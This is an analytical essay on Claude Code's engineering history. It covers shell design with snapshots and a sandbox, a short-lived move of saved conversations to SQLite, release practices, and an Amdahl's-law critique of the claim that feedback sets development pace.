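A shell is a program that runs the commands a person types in a terminal. Bash and Zsh are the two relevant here. If a programmer types `npm test`, the shell finds the program called npm, starts it, passes it the word "test" and shows the output.

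A shell also keeps some information between commands. It has a current directory, the folder where commands run, and the `cd` command changes it. It stores environment variables, which are named values that other programs can read. It also stores the user's aliases (short names for longer commands) and functions (small named scripts). Programmers usually define these in a file that the shell reads when it starts, `.bashrc` for Bash or `.zshrc` for Zsh.

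Claude Code needs a shell so the model can run the test runner, the compiler, Git and every other command-line program on the machine. It has relied on the shell more since 2025. *BashTool*, an outside description of an early version, reproduces instructions for the model to avoid the shell's search commands and use separate search tools. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code on macOS and Linux now omits those tools by default, and Claude searches through the shell.

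### One shell for the whole session

In Wolff's first version, which he called a persistent shell, Claude Code started one shell and kept it running. It sent the shell a command, waited for the result, passed that to the model and then sent the next command. If one command changed folders or set a variable, the change carried over to the next, as it does for a person working in a terminal. The instructions in *BashTool* told the model that it could rely on this.

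Although the idea was simple, the code was complicated. It had to detect when each command had finished, queue later commands, and recover from errors. A command with a syntax error could also disrupt the whole session. If Claude sent `echo "hello` without the closing quotation mark, the shell would wait for the rest of the text and treat the next command as part of it. The early version therefore checked each command's syntax before running it. Wolff found the work difficult but doable. Anthropic's changelog lists a fix for "some PersistentShell issues" in an entry dated 2 April 2025.

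Then the team built a batch tool, which let the model request several actions at once. Suppose Claude requests a search, a type check and a test, which take 2, 3 and 4 seconds. The persistent shell runs them in sequence, so they take 9 seconds in total. Three separate shells can run them in parallel, so they all finish in 4 seconds, the time of the slowest command.

This assumes that the computer can run all three at full speed and that no command needs another's result. If the model has to read each result before choosing the next command, parallel shells save no time. But agents spend a lot of time looking around a project, and the commands they use for this are mostly independent. Wolff said that parallel execution turned out to be very important for the agent's performance, and that the team hadn't known this at the start.

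A persistent shell is still a reasonable choice elsewhere. Anthropic's *bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, has them keep one session open and run several requested commands in order. This is slower than running the commands in parallel, but the developer doesn't have to rebuild the state that a running shell keeps.

### A fresh shell for each command

Wolff deleted the persistent shell and wrote a class that started a new shell for every command. This removed the queue, and a command with a missing quotation mark could now break only its own shell. But Claude Code now had to track the working directory itself, by recording the directory each command ended in and starting the next command there. Mistakes in this tracking confused both Claude and the user.

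Getting the output back was another problem, mainly because of Node, the software that runs Claude Code's JavaScript. In C or Python, a programmer can create a pipe, a channel that carries a program's output, and connect it later. Node requires the pipe to be in place before the command starts, which made it harder to handle errors. Node can also start the shell by itself, but Wolff said commands started about half as fast that way. The team tried many arrangements before one worked. Wolff didn't say which one, but Anthropic says the current version of Claude Code writes the output to a file while the command runs and reads the file afterwards.

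Wolff released the new version to colleagues and left it on for "maybe a day". The new shells did not read the startup files, so they lacked users' own settings. If everyone on a project ran its tests with the alias `t`, for example, Claude would get a command-not-found error. Colleagues told him he couldn't do this.

Wolff's description of this as a requirement the team discovered by releasing something is only partly convincing. The persistent shell had loaded people's settings, so a careful comparison of the two designs would probably have exposed the gap. The team did learn quickly from the release how much the settings mattered, though colleagues complained for a day.

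### Capturing the user's settings once

Wolff decided against going back to the persistent shell because the new version was already noticeably faster and its code was simpler without the queue. The team still needed a way to give every new shell the user's settings. Reading the startup file each time would work, but some of these files are slow. If one takes half a second, reading it for 200 commands adds 100 seconds.

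The team's answer was a snapshot, a script that recreates the user's settings:

1. Claude Code starts the user's shell once and lets it read the startup file.
2. It gets the shell to list the resulting aliases and functions, and saves them as a script.
3. For each command, it starts a new shell, which runs the saved script and then the command.
4. When the command finishes, it records the current directory for the next one.

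Even the order of the lines in the script matters. Suppose a startup file defines a function called `tidy`, which deletes temporary files with `rm`, and then makes `rm` an alias for `rm -i`, which prompts for confirmation before each deletion. Bash substitutes aliases when it reads a function's definition, so `tidy` still deletes without prompting. If the snapshot put the alias first, `tidy` would prompt for confirmation, and Claude's command would hang because nothing would answer.

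The snapshot restored most of what the persistent shell had offered, though not all of it:

| | Persistent shell | Fresh shell, no snapshot | Fresh shell with snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs independent commands in parallel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has the user's aliases and functions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps a change of directory | Yes | Only if Claude Code tracks it | Only if Claude Code tracks it |
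| Keeps a variable set by an earlier command | Yes | No | No |

The last row is still true. Anthropic's documentation warns that a variable set in one command is not available in the next, and advises users to activate any special Python environment before they start Claude Code. A directory change carries over only if the command succeeds and ends inside a directory the session is allowed to use. Otherwise, by default, Claude Code returns to the project directory and notifies Claude.

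Working out the snapshot took three weeks of trying versions on internal users. Wolff thought the result was still simpler than the persistent shell, because the complicated part was in its own file. He added that neither he nor Claude could think of another program that used the technique. OpenAI's *Config basics*, part of the documentation for the rival coding agent Codex, now lists a shell snapshot that is on by default and speeds up repeated commands. The page gives no source for the idea. Still, a competitor's use of the same technique is better evidence for it than the approval of the engineer who wrote it.

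### Seven months of faults

Wolff called the period after the three weeks of design a "seven-month journey" through problems that users had with their shells. Some startup files prompt the user and load different settings depending on the answer. Many people have the `rm` alias described above, and Claude could not reliably handle commands that stop for input. Aliases can refer to functions that refer back to aliases. Bash and Zsh differ enough that a fix for one may not work in the other. If the startup file produces an error, the snapshot should not save the error and repeat it before every command.

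Anthropic's changelog shows especially frequent changes in July 2025. On 10 July the team moved the snapshots from the system's temporary folder to Claude Code's own folder, to make commands more reliable. The next day it fixed snapshots for users whose folder names contained spaces. On 19 July it switched to keeping the snapshot in memory, because the files were causing errors. At the end of the month it repaired the shell setup for Windows users who had no `.bashrc`. In November Wolff again described a snapshot that began with a temporary file, so the team had apparently gone back to files by then.

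The faults continued after seven months. Release notes that Matins (2026) reposted in May 2026 include a fix for snapshots that left out functions whose names began with an underscore. Programmers often give such names to helper functions that other functions call. If a user has replaced `cd` with a function that calls `_record_visit`, and the snapshot includes the new `cd` but not `_record_visit`, `cd` fails every time Claude uses it.

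These months support Wolff's view of requirements better than the one-day release does. The team could easily have written "load the user's aliases" in a design document, but nobody could have listed in advance all the strange things people put in startup files. Writing the fixes probably wasn't the slow part, since a missing underscore or a space in a folder name takes only a small change to fix once someone has reported it. The three weeks of design are harder to fit to his argument, because the team had Claude's help and willing testers and still needed that long to find a version that worked.

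### Adding a sandbox

Later the team added a sandbox, which restricts the files and internet addresses a command can reach. Claude can then run commands more safely without asking the user about each one. The sandbox was about 3,000 lines of what Wolff called "really hairy stuff", but connecting it to the shell code was simple.

Adding the sandbox was simple because each command already ran in its own process. Many Unix programs take another command and run it. For example, `time npm test` runs the tests and then reports how long they took. A sandbox can work the same way. Claude Code puts the sandbox program in front of the command that starts the new shell, and the restrictions apply to that shell and everything it starts. The snapshot script still runs inside the shell, and neither the snapshot code nor the sandbox code depends on the other.

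With a persistent shell, the team would have had to run the whole session either inside or outside the sandbox. A command that needed wider access, for example to download a package, would have required a second shell with its own directory and variables, and Claude Code would have had to keep the two shells in sync.

Other features also suited the new design. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code added a setting in July 2025 that let users wrap Claude's shell commands in a program of their choice. In August, users could send a command to the background, so Claude could keep working while a web server ran. A server would have blocked every command behind it in the persistent shell's queue until somebody stopped it.

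Wolff took the sandbox's easy fit as evidence that he had chosen the right structure. This seems fair, since he had replaced the persistent shell for speed, not to prepare for a sandbox. But keeping the parts separate did not make the sandbox easier to write. The sandbox also protects less than its name might suggest, because Anthropic leaves it off by default and Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it.

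### Deleted tests and less help from Claude

The cursor's tests had survived every rewrite because a cursor should behave the same way regardless of how its code works. The persistent shell had "a ton of tests" too, but Wolff could not keep them, because many would have checked for behaviour that the team was giving up. For example, a test might set a variable in the first command and check that the second could read it, or check that the second command waited for the first to finish. Such tests could pass even while the design made Claude slow, and they would fail on the better replacement.

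If an engineer had asked Claude to speed up the shell and keep all the tests passing, that requirement would have ruled out the solution the team eventually chose. Somebody had to decide that the tests were wrong, and an agent that works by making tests pass can't determine that by running them.

Claude was also less useful than it had been for text input, and its ideas about what would work in Node "tended to be wrong", Wolff said. He gave no examples, but suggested it was because the shell code was "all about the dependencies" (Node, the operating system, two kinds of shell and each user's settings), whereas the cursor class had none. Claude could test its ideas about Node by running a few lines of code on the engineer's machine. But it had no access to a customer's `.zshrc`, so the team had to wait for the customer to report that something had broken.

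## Storing conversations in SQLite: added and removed in about two weeks

In the third story, Wolff moved Claude Code's saved conversations from plain files into SQLite, a widely used database, in spring 2025. About two weeks later, he removed the database and went back to plain files.

### Files that already worked

Claude Code saves each conversation so that a user can close the terminal and continue the next day. Wolff had recently reorganised this code to use JSONL files, in which each line is a separate record. The program appends each new message from the user or Claude as a line in that session's file. This worked fine, which Wolff later called the first warning sign, because he was about to replace it.

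SQLite is a library that runs inside another program and keeps a whole database in one file. It has an excellent reputation, and Wolff had learned early in his career that data belongs in a database. He also had two practical reasons for using it. First, when the team changed how Claude Code recorded tool calls, old conversations could fail to load. Drizzle, the library he planned to use on top of SQLite, supports migrations, which are scripts that convert existing data to a new layout. Second, some users have 15 or 20 copies of Claude Code open at a time, and he wanted those copies to share data safely. He later described this as the whole point of the change.

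Wolff added that his earlier successes with Claude had "emboldened" him to try it.

### Fifteen days

Users had been asking for a way to resume conversations, and Wolff held the feature back so that it could launch with the database. His first commit contained a table design he was proud of, but also a faulty dependency that broke his colleagues' development environment. The team reverted the commit at once, and he fixed it and merged it again later that day.

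Anthropic's changelog lists the resume feature on 30 April 2025. Within a week of the merge, people who could not start the new version were adding complaints to a public bug report. Wolff first tried to make Claude Code build the missing component on the user's machine. The component's maintainer joined the discussion, but the attempt failed.

He then made the database optional. According to the changelog entry for 2 May, two days after the one announcing the feature, anyone without database support would lose the ability to resume. These users had not chosen to go without it and had no obvious way to know why it was missing, so Wolff also had to add diagnostic warnings.

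A colleague later submitted code for running several processes without using the database. Wolff objected that this was exactly what the database was for. The colleague pointed him to pages in SQLite's documentation about its limits with multiple processes. Wolff read them, decided that the trouble was "just not worth it" and announced on Slack that he was taking SQLite out. He had prepared the change so that he could revert it cleanly.

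The changelog doesn't mention the removal. Wolff's count of 15 days puts it around the middle of May, shortly before Claude Code became generally available on 22 May.

### Why the program would not start

Claude Code reached users through npm, the standard package installer for JavaScript. Most npm packages contain only JavaScript, which runs wherever Node does. The package that Wolff chose, better-sqlite3, also contains native code, which a compiler has translated for one kind of processor and operating system. Installing it can go one of three ways:

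1. The installer finds a ready-made file for the user's machine, and everything works.
2. It finds none and compiles the code on the spot, which requires a compiler and Python.
3. Neither works, and a program that needs the component at startup crashes.

Wolff had used npm before, but mainly to install software on servers that he controlled. An engineer can fix a failed installation on a server once, but Claude Code's installation could fail on any user's machine. He realised he was "deeply on the wrong path" when he was checking users' Python settings to save conversations from a JavaScript program.

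Some users also install packages with pnpm, a popular alternative to npm. Wolff said pnpm doesn't really work with native components. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / WiseLibs/better-sqlite3 issues and pull requests* lists a bug report from about that time of better-sqlite3 being broken with pnpm 10, and another about Node 24.

The team got little warning from its own machines. Wolff said that test coverage was limited, and that Anthropic's strict security made it hard to set up something like a Windows machine. An engineer's computer is also a poor test for this fault because it probably already has a compiler and Python, so a missing ready-made file might only slow the installation. A Windows machine would have caught at most some of the failures, because Claude Code did not support Windows directly until July.

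Other developers have run into the same problem. Trellis, another tool installed through npm, removed better-sqlite3 one version after adding it, according to its *v0.6.0 beta.4* release notes. Installation failed if the ready-made file would not download and the user had no compiler. In *Cursor CLI throwing SQLITE error*, a forum thread from August 2025, a user reported that a database error had made Cursor's rival coding agent unusable. Another user suspected that the agent's native SQLite file was incompatible with an older version of Linux.

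This is less of an obstacle now because Node 22.5 and later include SQLite, so a program can use it without installing a native component. The independent project claude-code-studio switched to the built-in version for this reason, but still needs better-sqlite3 for people with older versions of Node.

### When two copies read and then write

The other faults concern SQLite itself. A transaction is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. According to SQLite's *Transaction*, many transactions can read at the same time, but only one can write. SQLite locks the whole database, whereas Postgres, the database Wolff was used to, can lock a single row and leave the rest open to other writers.

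For Claude Code, the lock alone would probably have caused little delay. If 20 open copies each saved a message every two seconds, and each save took 5 milliseconds, the database would be busy with writing 5% of the time. A harder problem arises when two transactions both read before they write. Suppose that two copies of Claude Code have the same conversation open, and its last message is number 10:

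1. Copy A starts a transaction and reads that the last message is number 10.
2. Copy B starts a transaction and reads the same thing.
3. Copy A writes message 11.
4. Copy B tries to write its own message 11, and SQLite returns an error called SQLITE_BUSY.

The error prevents the conversation from having two messages numbered 11. Waiting would not help. Under the locking rules in SQLite (2004), which cover the older of its two modes, A cannot finish writing to the file while B is still reading. B cannot write until A has finished, so one of them has to give up.

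Wolff was right to tell the audience that the application has to deal with this failure, but calling it "not retriable" was too strong. B can't just repeat step 4, but it can cancel its transaction, start again, read that the last message is now 11 and write message 12. SQLite also has a command, BEGIN IMMEDIATE, that reserves the right to write before the transaction reads anything. If B used it, B would have to wait or try again at step 2, when it has no outdated information to act on.

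Six months before the experiment, Willison (2024), in *Better docs for BEGIN IMMEDIATE TRANSACTION and SQLITE_BUSY*, described the problem on SQLite's own forum as one of the most common traps for people using SQLite, at least in web applications.

When asked after the talk, Wolff agreed that he could have worked out a solution and tested it. But he had wanted something "bulletproof" that would make multiple processes easier to handle, and with SQLite he had a new set of rules to follow. The old format mostly avoided the problem because each session had its own file, and two copies of Claude Code rarely needed to write to the same one.

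### Adding a rule to an existing table

Wolff's design used foreign keys, which are rules that link one table to another. For example, a foreign key can make the database reject a message whose conversation doesn't exist. He had forgotten the ON DELETE CASCADE option, which deletes a conversation's messages along with the conversation. To add it he had to replace the table, because SQLite, unlike Postgres, can't make that change to an existing table.

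SQLite's *ALTER TABLE* gives a 12-step procedure. The program switches off foreign keys, starts a transaction, creates a new table with the right rules, copies every row into it, deletes the old table and gives the new one the old name. It then checks that the links between tables are still valid, commits the transaction and switches foreign keys back on. The procedure is needed because SQLite stores a table's design as the text of the command that created it, which makes the design compact but hard to edit.

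Unless the rules are switched off, deleting a table can also delete data that depends on it. In *Does `PRAGMA defer_foreign_keys=ON` not*, a thread on a programming help forum, a developer wanted to add a default value to one column in a table of users. Deleting the old table also deleted all the users' posts, even though the developer had tried the commands that should prevent this.

Wolff complained that a program can write bad data while the rules are off, so the database no longer provides the protection he had chosen it for, though he called his demonstration "a bit of a contrived example". SQLite's procedure mostly addresses this problem. The check comes before the commit, so the program can still cancel the whole transaction if it finds a broken link. No other copy of Claude Code can add a bad row in the meantime, because only one transaction can write at a time.

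His practical objection was better. The migration would have to run when the user started Claude Code, on a machine the team could not observe. SQLite can add a simple column to a table of 10 million rows as quickly as to a table with one, but some other changes require rebuilding the table, which copies all its data. A user who only wanted to ask Claude a question would have to wait for the rebuild, and a mistake could destroy old conversations. Since April 2026, SQLite has not needed a rebuild to add or remove the rule that a column must not be empty, but it still needs one to add a foreign key.

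### Old and new versions in one database

Anthropic released a new version of Claude Code on most weekdays, and some users kept sessions open for days. Wolff said three versions could therefore be using the same database. When each session had its own file, a new version could usually leave older sessions' files unchanged, but a change it made to a shared database affected every copy still running.

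For example, a table might hold two saved conversations. The old version of the program stores only their numbers and titles. The new version adds a column for the project folder, so the resume menu can list only conversations about the current project.

| What happens | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The old version reads the table | 1, "Fix login" | 2, "Write docs" |
| The new version adds and fills in the folder column | 1, "Fix login", /shop | 2, "Write docs", /site |
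| The user renames conversation 1 in the old version, which replaces the whole row | 1, "Fix login page", empty | 2, "Write docs", /site |

The old version saved row 1 with only the fields it handles, which don't include the folder, so conversation 1 disappears from the menu for the shop project. Row 2 is intact because the old version never saved it. Both versions did what their programmers intended, and SQLite reports no error because the folder column can be empty.

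The old version could have avoided this by changing only the title in the row. But every part of the program has to follow that practice, including versions the team released before anybody thought of the new column. Wolff said it takes "a very mature software project" to guard against such mistakes reliably, and Claude Code was about two months past its first public release.

JSONL is safer here only because Claude Code adds lines without changing earlier ones, so an old version cannot blank out a field that a newer version wrote. Wolff could have used SQLite the same way, by only adding rows. That would have prevented this fault, but not the failed installations.

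### Consistency at a bank, availability in a tool

Wolff traced the episode to a wrong assumption about what he needed to protect. At the stock-trading company Robinhood, the database had been his "rock": even if engineers released faulty code, the database would prevent it from corrupting the records.

A financial firm has good reason to put consistency first, meaning that its data must always obey the rules. If a customer has $100 and two requests to withdraw $80 arrive together, the firm must not approve both. Rejecting a valid request, or even closing the service for an hour, is better than paying out money the customer doesn't have.

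Claude Code needed availability, meaning that it works when somebody wants to use it. A damaged conversation is annoying, but the user can start a new one, and the project's code is still on disk. If Claude Code doesn't start, the user can't use it at all. The team also learns less, because a program that crashes at startup may not be able to report why.

This explains why Wolff was right to remove the database once it was stopping people from working. The crashes came from the way he distributed SQLite, so they don't show that SQLite itself sacrifices availability. They would have been just as bad if the native component had done something unrelated to storage. Making the database optional had already dealt with much of the startup problem, but it left a feature that only some users had. That feature also took a growing amount of work to provide a kind of safety that the files had mostly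 provided by keeping sessions apart.

### What still goes wrong with the files

Claude Code went back to JSONL, which Wolff called "deeply imperfect". One problem is that a conversation can branch. Suppose a user sends message 1, Claude replies with message 2, and the user continues with message 3. The user then goes back to message 2 and asks something else, which becomes message 4. The file contains all four messages in order, but the current conversation is 1, 2, 4. To restore it, the program starts from message 4 and follows each message's link to its parent, the message before it in that conversation.

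This works only if every message after the first has exactly one parent. A database can enforce most of that with a foreign key and a rule against empty values. A text file has no such checks, and Wolff said the team couldn't guarantee the links, so users would see bugs in the resume menu.

Such problems were still occurring a year later. Anthropic's release notes from April 2026 list three relevant fixes. Before these fixes, Claude Code could resume a large session from an abandoned branch and lose the current conversation. When a nearby message was missing, it could connect a conversation to the unrelated conversation of a subagent (a helper that Claude starts for part of a task). It could also crash if the saved result of a file edit lacked the file's name.

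SQLite would not have prevented all of these. An abandoned branch is valid data, and the program chose the wrong branch. Strict links might have exposed the missing message earlier. The crash resembles the trouble with old tool calls that Wolff had hoped to solve with migrations, so he gave up something useful when he removed the database.

Wolff also worried about two processes appending to the same file. The operating system may write a long message in several pieces, and if another process writes between them, one message could land in the middle of another, leaving both unreadable. Wolff had not really seen this happen, but called it a "landmine". According to Anthropic's changelog, the team fixed a related fault in Claude Code's configuration file in July 2025 by using atomic writes, which replace a file's contents completely or not at all. Atomic writes suit a small file better than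 a long conversation that grows with every message.

Wolff still expects Claude Code to use SQLite eventually, probably for something like settings, where the layout should rarely change.

### Would reading have been enough?

Wolff said that releasing the database revealed some of the problems and that others were "poor due diligence on my part". He did not sort them completely, but the documentation makes it possible to do so:

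| Problem | What study could have shown beforehand | What the release added |
|---|---|---|
| The second of two writers gets an error | The exact sequence and a remedy | Nothing that Wolff described |
| A new foreign key requires a rebuild | All 12 steps | A reason to need one, since he had forgotten an option |
| An old version overwrites newer data | The risk, given daily releases and long sessions | Nothing that Wolff described |
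| The native component won't install | That it could fail on some machines | How many users it affected and how angry they were |

Only the problem in the last row took users to discover. Even so, Wolff could have learned from the package's bug reports that installation was fragile, though not how often it would fail for Claude Code's users. He could have found the other three problems by spending a few hours with the documentation or running a small test. His demonstrations for the talk reproduced those three without any customers, and he could have run the same tests before the first merge.

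The removal also doesn't fit well with his lesson that teams learn by shipping. After users complained, he made the database optional but was still willing to "press through the pain." He gave up after a colleague showed him the documentation. In the shell story, he had continued through similar trouble because the new design was already faster and simpler. The database had no such benefit yet, and he learned from the documentation that getting the one he was waiting for would take a lot more work.

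Even an engineer who had read about BEGIN IMMEDIATE and the 12 steps could reasonably have concluded that SQLite was manageable, and then released a program that many people couldn't start. The best plan was probably to read first and then release to a few volunteers. Trellis added its database in a beta version, so the failed installations affected people who had agreed to test unfinished software.

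Wolff said the experiment would have been a mistake if it had taken longer, but he was glad he tried it "given how fast all this went". The speed did limit the damage. But reading the documentation takes no longer when coding is fast, and Claude could have searched it for problems with multiple processes or written the two-copy test. Wolff didn't say whether he asked it to. His estimate of the time lost mainly covers his own 15 days, and leaves out the time of the users who could not start Claude Code and of the maintainer who tried to help them.

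## The argument that feedback, not coding, sets the pace

A team that can add a database and remove it again in about two weeks has less reason to debate beforehand whether it needs one. Wolff called the SQLite episode the most startling of his examples, and he built a general argument on the three stories:

1. Coding agents make software very cheap to build. Wolff said he could prototype any change he could think of by the end of a day.
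2. Teams used to spend a long time on requirements, design documents and meetings because building the wrong thing was expensive. Now they can build a design to find out whether it works.
3. Software improves only by changing, and a team finds out which changes are improvements by releasing them.
4. The advantage therefore goes to whoever learns fastest.

He closed by saying that when implementation takes no effort, "the feedback loop becomes everything". He distinguished the feedback loop from shipping speed, because a team that releases every hour but ignores the feedback learns nothing.

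The evidence is strongest for the claim that software now takes little human time to build, at least in a first version. The text input and the shell both needed months of repairs after their first versions worked. The model also uses computing power, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*. But by 2026 the team was applying the idea to much larger software. Thariq Shihipar, who also works on Claude Code, told Willison that he now favours rewriting old programs, which programmers have long warned each other against. His example was Bun, an alternative to Node. Its creator had written it by hand in about a year and then moved all of it to another programming language. Anthropic apparently began shipping Claude Code on the new version in June 2026. Shihipar said such rewrites need a good set of tests, which the team had for the text input but not, in any useful sense, for the shell.

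But teams also had reasons to plan besides the effort of writing code. A design discussion can stop two teams from building parts that don't fit together, or protect users from a bad release. The SQLite code took little effort to write, but people still couldn't start the program.

Wolff also went too far in calling the speed of learning the "only real advantage". According to *How Claude Code is built*, the model does almost all of the work in Claude Code, and the team writes as little code around it as possible. A better model can therefore improve the product even if the team learns nothing from its users. A rival with a faster feedback loop and a much worse model would probably still lose.

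### Releasing often and removing features

Wolff's main advice was to shorten the time between a change and its release. He recommended continuous deployment, in which every change that passes its checks goes straight to users. The Claude Code team already did this inside Anthropic and wanted to extend it to some outside users.

He also recommended making changes easy to reverse, by using feature flags and separate modules, and investing heavily in the system that builds and distributes the program. After a bad release, a team should ideally only have to "move a pointer". For example, a server might keep every version of a program and a record of which one is current. If version 12 crashes, an engineer changes the record back to version 11, and users' machines download the older version. This is quick because nobody has to rebuild the program, but it restores only the program. If version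 12 has already converted a user's saved conversations to a new format, version 11 may be unable to read them.

Wolff's last piece of advice was to unship, meaning that a team should "ship everything, and then edit later" rather than check in advance that each feature makes sense in the whole product. He said people have to suppress their egos somewhat to do this, because two colleagues may release similar features and then have to drop one or combine them. He admitted that Claude Code had a number of overlapping features and that the team was still working out how they fitted together.

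Leaving the editing until later creates problems that grow quickly as the team adds features. Ten features can interact in 45 pairs, and 20 in 190. Users also come to depend on features that the team may regard as experiments. By July 2026 the team was holding back features that missed the internal usage threshold Wu described. This is a more careful version of Wolff's advice. Engineers can still build and try almost anything, but the team drops most of the failures before customers depend on them.

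### How often the team releases

The best account of the team's pace is *How Claude Code is built*, from September 2025, for which Gergely Orosz of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer interviewed the team's founding members. About a dozen engineers made 60 to 100 internal releases and roughly one external release a day. Each engineer opened around five pull requests a day, while engineers at most technology companies open one or two.

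The team released a new internal package whenever an engineer made a change, so the internal figure is less extraordinary than it sounds. Twelve engineers making five pull requests each would produce 60 releases. In *Shipping like Claude Code*, a response to Orosz in the newsletter Refactoring, Luca put the total at 50 to 60.

Orosz's example of the to-do list, which shows the steps Claude plans to take, better illustrates how the team learns. Cherny built about 20 versions of it in a few hours over two days. He tried putting the list under Claude's latest action, in a panel that opened from the bottom of the screen and in a drawer that slid in, and finally attached it to the animated symbol that shows Claude is working. After the release, many users asked to see the whole list, so the team added a key for that. Cherny had made the prototypes quickly, but the team still needed users to point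 out a fairly obvious improvement.

The pace of external releases held up as the product grew. Anthropic's weekly summaries list nine version numbers for 13–17 April 2026 and six for the following week. Cherny's own pace rose. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted in December, he said he had landed 259 pull requests in 30 days, or nearly nine a day. They added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, so much of the work replaced or deleted existing code.

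According to *How Codex is built* (2026), OpenAI's Codex team made up to three or four internal releases a day and an external one every few days, although Codex had generated more than 90% of the Codex app's code. A high share of AI-written code therefore doesn't produce 60 releases a day by itself. The team also has to build a release system that can handle that many, which supports Wolff's emphasis on that work.

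But the Claude Code team did not necessarily learn 20 times as fast, because past some point, releasing more often just divides the same feedback among more versions. At the rate O'Reilly reported, one message every 5 to 10 minutes, the internal feedback channel received 144 to 288 messages a day. With 60 to 100 releases a day, that is between one and five messages per release, and some of those must concern older features.

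### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law shows how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, but the arithmetic applies to any sequence of steps:

speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/k)

Here p is the share of time spent on the step, and k is how many times faster that step becomes. The term 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p/k is the time the improved step still takes.

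Suppose a team spends two weeks designing a feature, four weeks coding it, and two weeks releasing it and collecting feedback. Coding takes half the time, so p is 0.5. If an agent cuts the coding from 20 working days to one, k is 20 and the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.025), or about 1.9, close to the limit of 2 that the team would reach if coding took no time.

| | Design | Coding | Release and feedback | Whole cycle | Pace |
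|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 |
| Coding takes one day | 2 weeks | 0.2 weeks | 2 weeks | 4.2 weeks | 1.9 |
| Design also takes two days | 0.4 weeks | 0.2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 3.1 |
| Feedback also takes one week | 0.4 weeks | 0.2 weeks | 1 week | 1.6 weeks | 5 |

The cuts to design and feedback save 2.6 weeks. Without the agent, they would have shortened an eight-week cycle to 5.4 weeks, making it only 1.5 times as fast. With the agent, they shorten a 4.2-week cycle to 1.6 weeks, making it 2.6 times as fast. The core of Wolff's argument is therefore sound, because once coding is fast, the same improvement elsewhere speeds up the whole cycle much more.

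Under the law, however, design limits the pace as much as feedback does, because each still takes two weeks when coding takes a day. Feedback becomes the main limit only if the team can also shorten design by building things to test them. Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel company Agoda, would dispute that. According to InfoQ (2026), he thinks coding was never the real bottleneck and that work now piles up in specification and verification, which depend on human judgment. In the invented team, if design stays at two weeks, halving the feedback time gives a speed-up of 2.5, not 5.

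On design, the Claude Code team's experience supports Wolff's argument. Wu told Willison that product managers used to spend six months agreeing on a detailed specification before anyone wrote code, and that the time from idea to built feature had fallen from 6–12 months to perhaps a week. Although she was describing common practice rather than reporting a measurement, a fall that large must come mostly from skipping the long planning stage.

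The result also depends heavily on p. An O'Reilly article on AI and productivity estimates that writing code is only about 20% of a developer's job. Eliminating that 20% would raise the pace by a factor of just 1.25. The 20% is a share of a person's working hours, while the invented team's 50% is a share of the calendar, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. A developer waiting a week for users' reactions can spend that week on other work.

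That is also the main limit of the calculation. Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work done in sequential steps, while a team can build a second feature as it waits for reactions to the first. Faster coding therefore increases the number of experiments even if each one takes just as long. But the team can't use feedback it doesn't yet have, so a feature can go through about 12 rounds of revision a year with a 4.2-week cycle and about 32 with a 1.6-week cycle.

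Running more experiments in parallel also creates a new constraint, because somebody has to choose them and interpret the results. In 2026, Anthropic applied Amdahl's law to its own work and named human code review as a new bottleneck. It also said its staff were now producing far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

### The slower loops

Wolff expected the next gains to come from three slower parts of development: making sense of bug reports, evals sensitive enough to detect small effects, and CI. Andrew Ng's *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* illustrates the differences in speed. A coding agent may build and test a new version every few minutes, while a developer reviews the product every few tens of minutes or hours. Feedback from outside users rarely takes less than hours and can take weeks.

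Agents can shorten the path from a bug report to a fix. Wu told Willison that a team can ask Claude Tag to watch a Slack channel, open a pull request for every bug report and notify the engineer who last changed that code. This works best when the report describes a definite fault. Feature requests are harder because, as Wu told O'Reilly, the right feature often differs from what users ask for.

Evals matter because the team also changes Claude Code by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. An ordinary test can't show whether a new sentence there makes Claude slightly better or worse. If Claude succeeds at 80% of tasks, its score on a random set of 100 will typically vary by about 4 percentage points by chance, so a 2-point improvement would be too small to detect reliably. The team would need to run each version of the prompt on about 3,200 tasks for a 2-point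 gain to be twice the typical chance difference between their scores. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number, but a good eval is still slow to build and costly to run.

In July 2026, Wu said the team was not fully confident that a given prompt change was an improvement. The team was adding evals for behaviour that annoyed users, such as Claude telling them to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part task and asking whether to continue.

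CI is simpler to improve, and the benefit is easy to calculate. An engineer who needs five attempts waits two and a half hours if the tests take 30 minutes, but only 15 minutes if they take three.

Anthropic's work on the speed of claude.ai shows how much a team can do when a computer supplies the feedback. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a sprint that August in which Claude built benchmarks, made changes and measured the results. The team shipped 3,000 changes, and the time within which three-quarters of fresh page loads were ready for typing fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55. The team could measure speed without waiting for users' opinions, and everyone agreed that faster was better. Few product decisions are like that; Cherny, for example, could not have used a benchmark to find out where people wanted their to-do list.

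### What other teams would need

Some of the Claude Code team's advantages are hard to copy. The team uses its own product, so its engineers notice many problems without asking anyone. Luca concluded that most teams couldn't work this way, because their engineers aren't users and their features need work from designers and other teams. An engineer who writes scheduling software for hospitals, for example, can't learn from their own use whether it suits a night nurse.

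Wolff urged everyone in the audience to dogfood, by which he meant using AI throughout their work. That is good advice for speeding up development, but it doesn't replace being a user of the product they're building, since a team that makes payroll software can use Claude all day without learning what payroll clerks need.

The method also needs users who forgive mistakes. Programmers are more tolerant than most, and many will report a fault in useful detail, but they have limits. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version in which Claude could carry on if the user did not answer a question within 60 seconds. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature*, complained that Anthropic updated the documentation only afterwards, and explained how to turn off automatic updates. Users who do this stop trying new versions, so the team loses some of the feedback that frequent releases are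 supposed to bring.

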